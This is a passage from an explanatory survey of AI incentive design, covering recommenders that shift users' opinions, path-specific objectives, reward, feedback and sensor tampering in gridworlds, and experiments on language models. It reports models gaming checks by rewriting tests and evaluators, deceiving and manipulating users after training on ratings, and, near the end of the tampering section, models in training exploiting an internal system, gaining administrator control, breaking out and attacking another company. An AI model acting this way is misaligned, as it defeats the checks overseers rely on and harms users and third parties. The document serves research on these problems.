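The prediction must exclude the effect of earlier posts on the user. A model trained on clicks from the end of the month would predict 0.8 for polarising posts and bring back the original problem. Carey, Langlois and colleagues suggest learning from users who have each seen only one post, or assuming that the response to one post does not depend on the others.

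A reader pointed out drawbacks to both suggestions in the discussion of Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of this repair. The independence assumption is false in practice, and using one post per user discards most of the data. The repaired system may also get far fewer clicks. In the reader's example, a site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but those who do become so keen on pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. The repaired recommender does not account for the change in taste, so it shows cat posts.

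A designer can also cut paths by making an agent short-sighted. *MONA* (2025) applies the path test to agents that act over many steps, and trains each action on its immediate reward and an approval score. An agent trained this way has a control incentive on the state and rewards that directly follow its action, but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has incentives on all of them. The agent trained with MONA still has reason to influence the approval score.

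### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the first repair. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence. Political beliefs are one example, since it may be unethical for a designer to rank them. The market price of an asset is another, because a trading program that deliberately moves the price may be breaking the law. They remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate part instead of looking for the right reward.

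Their method uses path-specific effects, which Pearl defined in 2001. A path-specific effect is the change in an outcome when an action's influence spreads only along chosen paths, while everything off those paths behaves as it would have under a default action. If Z is the delicate part of the environment and ā is the default action, the agent chooses the action a that maximises the expected value of

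U<sub>a, Z<sub>ā</sub></sub>,

the utility of doing a while Z takes the value it would have had under ā. For an agent with several decisions, the designer also has to assume a policy for the later ones.

With plain posts as the default, the recommender evaluates both kinds of post as if the user were moderate, so it compares 0.5 with 0.4 and chooses plain. The choice depends on the default. If the default were polarising posts, the recommender would evaluate both kinds as if the user were extreme, compare 0.6 with 0.8 and choose polarising. It has no incentive to control the user's opinion in either case.

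Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the delicate variables. The designer can simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, use a rule for how the variables normally change, or freeze them at their current values. Rewarding predicted clicks is an example of the last approach.

An example shows how an agent trained this way differs from one that avoids changing things. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the person's position as the delicate variable, frozen at "on the path", takes the long path. Farquhar and colleagues then made this agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. When that happened, it took the short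 path, because it still responds to changes in the delicate variable.

### An experiment with drifting preferences

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulates a recommendation service to study systems that change the data they later receive. Farquhar and colleagues used the simulation to test path-specific objectives. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, neural networks choose articles for a sample of users and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and so appear more often. Users also become more interested in the topics they see. The networks learn by gradient descent, and every ten steps copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst.

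This selection step rewards networks for changing their users, because a network that has made its users' tastes more predictable gets more clicks and is more likely to survive. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence loyalty, since a good service may earn it. They computed each network's survival score as though preferences had followed a default course, and they tried three defaults. Preferences either stayed at their starting values, changed as they would have under a recommender that chose at random, or shifted so that each user type's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step.

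Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences. The version based on a random recommender did best, by a small margin. All three were about as accurate as the ordinary system, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and the corrections added less than 15% to the training time.

Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, which moves networks between groups of users so that a network benefits less from changes it has caused. It worked in their simpler tests but not well in the recommendation service. In Farquhar and colleagues' runs, it slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, and the drift increased. Accurate networks show people the same topics more often, which is enough to change their tastes in this simulation. Preferences also drifted under the path-specific objectives, and even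 with completely random articles.

### Influence without an incentive

The main weakness of both repairs, as the continuing drift shows, is that an agent with no incentive to control opinion can still change it as a side effect. Suppose moderate users click on polarising posts at a rate of 0.55 instead of 0.4. The repaired recommender, which assumes that users stay moderate, then prefers polarising posts, 0.55 against 0.5, and these posts make the users extreme.

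Farquhar and colleagues therefore need to assume what they call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate variables are unlikely to harm them. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand influence from many directions. A single counterexample can refute stability, but nobody has a general way to prove it. The assumption looks doubtful for recommenders, because the posts that best suit a user's current views may also radicalise the user.

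Armstrong and Gorman describe how the repair can fail even when no such coincidence exists. Their example is a mobile game that matches new players against stronger opponents with expensive weapons. The new player loses, blames the opponent's weapon and buys one like it. Suppose a cheap longsword and an expensive mace are equally good. Losing to the mace makes the player overrate it, but also teaches the player how to use it. To ignore the first effect, the system has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use the mace without overrating it. No such player appears in its data. The data fit both a model in which purchases depend on the player's ranking of weapons and one in which they depend on skill. Under the second model, the repair changes nothing and the system keeps promoting the mace.

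The recommender has the same problem. By the end of the month, every user who has seen polarising posts is extreme, so the data contain the click rates 0.5 and 0.8 but not 0.4, the rate for moderate users shown polarising posts. A click model that attributes the whole 0.8 to the posts fits the data perfectly and leads the repaired recommender to polarise everyone. Clicks from the first day would supply the missing rate, because users are still moderate then.

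In reply, the researchers who had proposed the concept agreed that a system may still influence a variable even without a control incentive on it. They had already added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish subgoals from side effects. Armstrong and Gorman's example suggests a more serious problem than "side effect" implies, since the system can end up behaving just as a manipulative one would.

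First-day data are not enough when effects build up over several steps, because Farquhar and colleagues point out that no experiment can measure the path-specific effects they need beyond one step. Suppose a post affects how long someone stays on the site, which affects tomorrow's clicks both directly and by changing the person's opinions. The objective should count the direct effect and ignore the one through opinions. Calculating the direct effect requires knowing tomorrow's clicks for a person who stayed as long as the new post would keep them, but whose opinions developed as if they had stayed only as long as the default post would keep them. The designer can simulate this person but not observe them, and so has to make further assumptions or use an approximation. Even an inaccurate approximation can remove the incentive, as long as the values it assigns to the delicate variables do not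 depend on the agent's action.

### Which preferences to hold fixed

Even with all these measurements, the designer would still have to decide which opinions the recommender should serve. A user who arrives already extreme clicks on polarising posts at a rate of 0.8 and plain ones at a rate of 0.6, so a recommender that freezes opinions at their starting values keeps showing that user polarising posts.

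*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with an imaginary user called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first such post earns a reward of −100, and each later one earns 100 because Bob's preferences have changed. A system that adds up rewards as Bob gives them will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. A system that uses only his initial preferences will leave him alone if he starts out uninterested, but will keep him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one.

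Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour in many settings. The designer of a path-specific objective still makes this choice when picking the default.

### Systems trained on user feedback

A language model trained on its users' ratings is in a similar position to the recommender, because its replies can affect the person who rates them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model lied about failed bookings, encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political views.

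In the therapy setting, the model could earn reward without changing users, who already wanted to do something harmful and rewarded it for approving. In the setting closest to the recommender, users were unsure about a choice, such as whether to try smoking. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Its replies raised its ratings by influencing the user's choice, and the path test is meant to detect this kind of influence. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic.

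They also varied how many of the therapy users would reward harmful replies. When only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model replaced lying with the subtler tactic of talking users out of booking. The experiment shows that a model can learn these strategies through ordinary training when ratings reward them, but not how often real users' ratings do so.

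Some evidence about real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified the problem. Users in small-scale trials had liked the model. The incident does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update changed several other things. It also doesn't show that the model learned to change people, since it could please them without doing so.

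*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their new behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence points to the recommender's adaptation as the cause, rather than persuasion by the campaign or the appeal of novelty. The experiment shows that a recommender can turn a temporary change in people's behaviour into a lasting one, though this is not a case of a recommender manipulating its users, because the platform started the change.

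In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

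These correlations suggest that users' ratings would reward the behaviour, but they do not show that training on ratings caused it. Ratings may also not reflect the harm, since most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated still held those beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training in place of a person. Its designers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Replacing users' ratings with such a model would therefore not reliably remove the incentive.

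## A gridworld agent that can change its own reward function

A content recommender can change the people whose clicks make up its reward, but the rule that turns clicks into reward stays fixed. In practice that rule is a program running on a computer, and a capable agent might alter it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) study this possibility in a gridworld, a small simulated world of square tiles.

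The grid contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area, and the agent pushes objects by walking into them. The intended reward at each time step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The actual reward depends on two parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks, each of which is either 1 or −1. Each parameter has its own tile, and the parameter's sign flips when the agent steps on that tile. Another tile represents the user, who sets both parameters to their intended values whenever the agent visits. At the start both parameters have the wrong sign, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

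Suppose the gridworld has one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The table shows the reward per time step once the agent has finished moving objects.

| What the agent does | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| visits the user, then brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| avoids the user, then brings in both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| flips the diamond parameter, then brings in everything | 3 | −1 |

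An agent that maximises the reward it receives will do the last of these if it has enough time for the extra steps to be worthwhile.

### The path through the reward function

The causal influence diagram repeats the same pattern at every time step t. The state S<sub>t</sub> is the position of everything in the gridworld, Θ<sub>t</sub> is the implemented reward function (here, the two parameter values), A<sub>t</sub> is the agent's action and R<sub>t</sub> is the reward. One more node, Θ<sub>*</sub>, is the intended reward function, which never changes. Arrows run from S<sub>t</sub> and Θ<sub>t</sub> to R<sub>t</sub>. The next state depends on the current state and action. The next implemented function depends on the current function, the state, the action and Θ<sub>*</sub>, because a visit to the user makes the parameters match what the user wants.

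The designers want the agent to earn reward by moving diamonds, along the path A<sub>1</sub> → S<sub>2</sub> → R<sub>2</sub>. But the diagram also contains the path A<sub>1</sub> → Θ<sub>2</sub> → R<sub>2</sub>, so it allows an instrumental control incentive on the implemented reward function. The agent has this incentive in the example because flipping the diamond parameter changes a diamond's contribution from −1 to 1. It would have no such incentive if the initial function already gave the maximum reward in every state.

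The user's corrections also reach the reward through Θ<sub>2</sub>, so the graph alone doesn't show whether a change is a correction or tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add conditions under which the user expects the implemented function to end up matching the intended one. In the gridworld, the agent must not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles. The agent tampers if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions.

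The modeller must also decide which tiles count as the reward function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) notes that a modeller is free to split or merge variables. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can outperform people on a wide range of cognitive tasks.) Merging Θ<sub>t</sub> into the state gives a coarser diagram of the same gridworld, in which pushing a diamond and flipping a parameter are both ways of changing the state, so an analyst could not find tampering in the diagram.

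### Rewriting the code and influencing the feedback

Stepping on a parameter tile corresponds to rewriting the reward code. People often call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and forgot to eat and sleep. A capable agent could similarly set its own score in some versions of Super Mario, where a particular sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game.

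Walking around the user is feedback tampering, because the agent doesn't change the reward function's code but influences the information that people use to update it. Feedback tampering and directly changing the reward function both differ from gaming a badly designed reward function, as when a boat in a racing game circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. The boat's reward function works as written. An agent can also corrupt the inputs to a sound reward function so that it gives the wrong reward. Modeling this requires a different diagram.

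File permissions can protect reward code, but feedback is harder to protect because people usually base it on the agent's own behaviour. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) prepared a language model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, so it usually preferred the ones with the word. A reward model trained on these rankings learned to favour the word itself, scoring the answer containing "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs with otherwise similar content. Training the language model on this reward raised the share of its answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

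The effect disappeared when the answers with and without the word were equally good. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built in the correlation, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to change its reward. The experiment shows that a model's outputs can shape its reward function through honest raters, even if the model has no access to the code.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

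Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent predicts the future states that each plan would lead to, and scores them all with the reward function it has now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. At step k, the agent replaces the first of these sums with the second:

Σ<sub>t>k</sub> R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>) → Σ<sub>t>k</sub> R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>).

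For the first decision, this replaces the arrows from Θ<sub>2</sub> and Θ<sub>3</sub> to the rewards with arrows from Θ<sub>1</sub>. The agent cannot influence Θ<sub>1</sub>, which is already set when it acts. The agent no longer gains by flipping the diamond parameter, because it still counts a diamond as −1 when it evaluates the plan.

However, if the parameters have changed by the time of its next decision, the agent uses the new function for that decision. It may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again. The design has two versions, which differ in whether the agent plans for such reversals.

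An agent that takes later changes into account treats its future decisions as if other agents were making them, each with its own reward function. The path A<sub>1</sub> → Θ<sub>2</sub> → A<sub>2</sub> → S<sub>3</sub> → R<sub>3</sub> remains, because changing the reward function changes what the agent does next. The agent therefore has an incentive to preserve its present reward function. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems would generally have this incentive. In the gridworld, the agent gathers rocks and avoids both the parameter tiles and the user. Its intended reward is −2, lower than the −1 of the agent that rewrites its reward function.

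Preservation is the only incentive left on the reward function if three assumptions hold, each of which means that certain arrows are missing from the diagram:

- The implemented function does not directly affect the state. This fails if other people or programs can read it, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- Reward functions carry no information about how the state will change. Otherwise the agent might alter its function to learn something from the user's reaction.
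- The reward for a future step depends on the state at that step and not on which function is in place by then.

The agent that ignores later changes to its reward function plans as though it will choose all its future actions using its present one. This removes the arrow from Θ<sub>2</sub> to A<sub>2</sub> in the agent's planning, which also removes the last path from its action through Θ<sub>2</sub> to reward. The agent therefore has no incentive to change or preserve the function, even without the second assumption. In the gridworld, it sets out to gather rocks, passes the user on the way, receives the correction and then gathers the diamond.

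That good outcome depends partly on the layout of the grid. The agent has no reason to avoid or visit the user, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep gathering rocks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say the choice between versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Some standard learning algorithms may already behave like one version or the other. For example, Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action at the next step, so it may ignore later changes to the reward function.

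Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, applied the idea of current-reward-function optimisation to deep reinforcement learning. When the agent receives a reward that differs from its learned reward model's prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with the present reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

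They tested the method on six tasks and a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch changes the reward for each rock from −1 to 10. The ordinary learners exploited the flaws in the reward, while the new method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Freezing the reward model after initial training was enough alone in five of the seven tasks. On the simulated robots, training with the full method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

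The method needs initial data free of reward hacking, a broad term for scoring well by unintended means. When Opryshko and colleagues varied the amount of this data in one task, the agent with none did no better than the ordinary learner. They also warn that a bad initial reward model can entrench bad preferences. In the original gridworld, where the agent starts out valuing rocks, the method would probably reject what the agent learned from the user's correction, because acting on it would mean gathering fewer rocks.

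### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

An agent can also accept and plan for people's updates to its reward function, as long as it cannot steer the result. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe two ways to build such a process.

In direct learning, the diagram omits the implemented functions, and rewards depend on the intended function Θ<sub>*</sub>. The agent does not know Θ<sub>*</sub> and treats the user's actions as evidence about it. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants diamonds and not rocks, or rocks and not diamonds. Any arrangement of objects is then worth 0 on average. If the agent first visits the user and finds out, it can earn 1 by bringing in the diamond or 2 by bringing in the rocks, an average of 1.5.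 Flipping a parameter gains the agent nothing, since it neither changes what the user wants nor reveals it. The visit is equally likely to raise the probability of "diamonds" from 0.5 to 1 or lower it to 0, so the agent cannot expect to shift its own conclusion in either direction.

The agent still has an incentive to make the user's data more informative. This is usually desirable, but it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. The result also depends on versions of the three assumptions above. The data must not directly affect the state or the rewards, and it must not reveal anything about how the world works beyond what the user wants.

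A greater practical difficulty is that the agent needs a rule for how the user's behaviour reflects Θ<sub>*</sub>. The agent never observes Θ<sub>*</sub>, so it cannot learn this rule from experience and the designer has to supply it. One common rule assumes that people are more likely to choose actions that serve their goals better, but data the agent has corrupted may not follow this pattern. If the rule is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

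The other method uses a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have been in place if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. This treats the reward function much as a path-specific objective treats a user's opinions. The diagram has two copies of most nodes, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. Arrows from the counterfactual reward functions to the rewards replace those from the actual reward functions. In the gridworld, the safe policy might be for the agent to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the parameters would then favour diamonds, so it gathers the diamond.

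Under the same three assumptions as before, the agent's only remaining incentive is to make the actual reward function more informative about the counterfactual one. The designer need not supply a rule for interpreting the user, but the agent has to learn how people update the function, and people must update it the same way in both worlds. A correction the user would not have made under the safe policy may have no effect. For example, an agent might disregard a user who changed their mind after seeing what the agent had done.

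Both methods can require a lot of computation, but they let the agent prepare for several possible objectives at once, which may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest combining them with the design that ignores later changes, and applying that design to the learning process. The agent would then not resist if the user replaced a faulty learning process.

### Where human feedback enters

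Two well-known proposals for learning what people want differ in where they put the feedback. In one, reward modelling, people judge or demonstrate behaviour, and a model trained on this feedback supplies the reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw arrows to the feedback from past states, past actions and the person's preferences, and from the feedback to later rewards. The agent's actions can therefore affect its reward through the feedback, as they did in the experiment with the word "AI".

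In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an agent act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent infers it by watching the person. In the causal influence diagram, the arrow into the reward comes directly from the person's preferences rather than from their feedback, so the person's behaviour can mislead the agent about the reward but cannot change it.

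This is a form of direct learning, but its diagram breaks one of the assumptions because the person's actions also change the state. The agent may therefore have reason to influence the person both for the effects of their actions and for what they reveal. For instance, it might manoeuvre the person into carrying a diamond for it.

The same comparison works for systems that answer questions. A system rewarded for accurate share-price forecasts might predict that a company will soon be worthless. If enough people believe the forecast, the company may go bankrupt because of it. The diagram therefore has a path from the answer through the world to the reward. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes this path by rewarding the system for being right about a world in which nobody reads its answer. In AI safety via debate, two systems argue and a person's verdict decides which one gets the reward.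 The path through the person's judgement must stay in this case, because the systems are meant to earn reward by persuading the judge.

### Language models that rewrite their tests

In 2021, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues thought most agents were not yet capable of serious tampering, but expected it to become more common. Language models have since done it. In the experiment closest to the gridworld, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave models write access to the tests that determined their reward during training on coding tasks. The models learned to replace the checks with print statements that always pass. This was a deliberate stress test, since developers can normally deny a model permission to edit its tests.

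Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the effect of removing the arrow from a model's grade of its own work to its reward. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own work. The grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the reward came from an outside measure. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries and set its own reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality score stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.20 under ordinary training. Its grades exceeded its quality scores by 0.92. Without the arrow, the gap was still 0.55 on summaries, but there was little or no inflation on arithmetic and on classifying film reviews. The incentive therefore explains part of the inflation, and the rest is overconfidence that does not depend on it.

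Models also alter scoring code when nobody has set them up to do it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 replaced one task's evaluator with a function that always reported success. On another task, it redefined the equality test so that its answer matched whatever the scorer compared it with. o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, where the model could read the whole scoring function. Asking it not to reward hack made little difference. On one task, it planned a hack in 70% of runs with that instruction and 80% without it.

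*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and counted tampering with evaluation code separately from other exploits, such as copying answers from hidden files. Total exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers trained mainly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but relied more on imitating examples afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. The rate for o3 was 11.8%, and tampering was its most common type of exploit. Restricting file access, protecting the evaluation code and taking other precautions cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of task success.

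Earlier evidence came from a more artificial setup. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward function (in fewer than 1% of trials), although nobody had trained them to do that. Neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated this behavior. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cautions that such a curriculum may not arise naturally.

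### How well the theory predicted this

The theory correctly predicted that agents trained on a score would sometimes tamper with the scoring code if they could reach it, and that blocking access would reduce tampering. It did not predict how often they would tamper. If tampering raises the reward, every optimal policy tampers, but most models in these tests usually did not. Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits, and o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The diagram is the same for both versions, so it cannot explain the increase, which seems to depend on how much work an honest solution takes.

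The theory is about agents that maximise reward, but some apparent reward hacking earns less reward than doing the task as intended. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had language models play older safety gridworlds. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarded tile and averaged a reward of 9, while another model completed laps as intended and averaged 24.

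METR's results raise a further difficulty, because o3 received no reward for its scores in those tests. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues had anticipated such cases, arguing that a system still acts after training as if it were maximising its training reward, so a diagram of its training can predict its later behaviour. METR similarly suggests that the models learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over. But a habit of cheating need not involve any concern for the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide evidence that o3 had come to favour whatever would grade it. They taught o3 that the grader's preferences conflicted with people's instructions. According to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, o3 sided strongly with the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

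It is less clear that tampering grows with capability. Rogero finds that newer models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that studies disagree about whether they hack more often. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one task set, and that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model on another set. Other researchers found less hacking among more capable models. Many recent cases involve stealing answers, which does not change the reward function and so falls outside this part of the theory.

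Everitt, Hutter and colleagues doubted that isolating the reward process would keep working as agents improved, so they looked for designs that remove the incentive. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 supports that doubt. Rogero reports that models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI revoked their access and fixed the flaws in early July. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon after they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

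## An agent that can corrupt what its reward function sees

Protecting a reward function from changes does not protect the information it uses. In an example from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied an extreme version of this problem, in which a "delusion box" lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They compared agents that seek reward, agents that pursue a goal, agents that try to predict their observations and agents that seek knowledge.

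In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) restates their argument about the reward-seeking agent. Suppose the reward is at most 1 per step, the box always delivers 1, and the agent averages r < 1 without it. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability p, trying to use it is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent should therefore try to use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.83 when r is 0.8. An agent that has already tried the box is nearly certain that it exists, so even a small gain in reward is reason enough to keep using it.

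Ring and Orseau argue that knowledge-seeking agents would not consistently choose the box. Hibbard wanted a remedy for agents with other goals, so he proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compares this with watching a film, which changes people's picture of a make-believe world but not of the real one.

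### The path through the sensor

In Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' causal influence diagram for this problem, the agent and the reward function both receive an observation O<sub>t</sub> and have no direct access to the state S<sub>t</sub>. The observation depends on the state and on Θ<sup>O</sup><sub>t</sub>, a node for how the sensor turns states into observations. The designers want the agent to earn reward along the path A<sub>1</sub> → S<sub>2</sub> → O<sub>2</sub> → R<sub>2</sub>. But the diagram also contains the path A<sub>1</sub> → Θ<sup>O</sup><sub>2</sub> → O<sub>2</sub> → R<sub>2</sub>, so it allows an instrumental control incentive on the sensor.

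One example is a version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld in which the agent sees only four nearby tiles. It can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view of all four tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

Some changes to a sensor are harmless, as when a robot turns its head. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it moves the relationship between the observation and the task outside the range the designers intended. The definition must refer to the task because a camera with a picture taped over its lens still records what is in front of it, namely the picture. As with the reward function, the modeller must decide which part of the world counts as the sensor.

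If an agent shares its camera with the reward function, covering the camera also stops the agent from seeing where it is going, which discourages tampering. The diagram represents this deterrent as a path from the observation through the agent's next action to later reward. Giving the reward function its own camera removes the deterrent and makes tampering more attractive.

### Rewarding belief instead of the image

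Suppose a camera watches the goal area and the agent earns 1 if the image shows a diamond there. Bringing in a diamond succeeds with probability 0.8. Covering the lens with a picture of a diamond succeeds with probability 0.95, and if it fails, the camera shows an empty goal. The agent has time for only one of these.

Under Hibbard's proposal, the reward could instead be the probability that the agent assigns to a diamond being in the goal. An agent that brings in the diamond and looks becomes certain whether a diamond is there, so its reward is either 1 or 0 and averages 0.8. An agent that covers the lens knows that it left the diamond where it was, so its reward is 0.

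| What determines the reward | Bring in the diamond | Cover the lens |
|---|---|---|
| the image | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| the belief of an agent that allows for the picture | 0.8 | 0 |
| the belief of an agent that trusts every image | 0.8 | 0.95 |

An agent with an accurate model of the world cannot expect changing its sensors to raise its belief that a diamond is in the goal. If a plan puts a diamond there 80% of the time, that belief must average 0.8 after the agent follows the plan, however clearly the agent sees.

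This remedy removes the arrow from the observation to the reward, but observations still inform beliefs, so a longer path runs from the action through the lens, the image and the belief to the reward. The path test therefore cannot rule out tampering, and protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimate. If the agent assigns probability b to a real diamond after seeing its own picture, covering the lens earns 0.95b on average, which is better than doing the task once b exceeds about 0.84.

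Hibbard replies, on a page called *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that inaccurate models cause simpler and worse failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. But agents don't seek out most mistakes, whereas an agent that searches for high-scoring plans will tend to find the ones its model overrates, and covering the lens may be one of them.

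The reward must also depend on the belief in the right way. Suppose it is 1 whenever the belief is above 0.75 and 0 otherwise. An agent that brings in the diamond and looks still earns 0.8 on average. If it had time to cover the lens as well, it would never find out whether it had succeeded, so its belief would stay at 0.8 and it would earn 1 every time. Everitt and Hutter (2016) likewise conclude in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that basing utility on an agent's estimate of the state does not rule out self-delusion, because some utility functions directly favour it.

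The reward function also has to interpret the belief correctly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1) before an update and as (0.1, 0.9) after it. A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. If the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions, only an agent that plans for such updates may have reason to prevent them, as with changes to a reward function.

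Finally, the belief has to include the facts that matter for the task. For a model trained to predict future observations, tracking the real diamonds is useful only if a later observation might reveal them. This can happen in the gridworld, because trying to add a fifth fake removes all the others and clears the agent's view.

A reward function with access to the agent's full history could avoid the problem by rewarding only the right sequence of actions. In the gridworld, that sequence is to take one step up, walk right and stop. However, a designer who already knows the right sequence could simply program the agent to follow it.

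### Rewards made of blocks

Most simulators send the agent its reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulator, *REALab*, without such a channel. It stores each number as the distance between two blocks in the agent's three-dimensional world, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving the "offset" block falsifies one reading, and moving the "base" block falsifies all later ones. The blocks can hold both the score that the reward function reads and the reward that it sends, so an agent can tamper with either.

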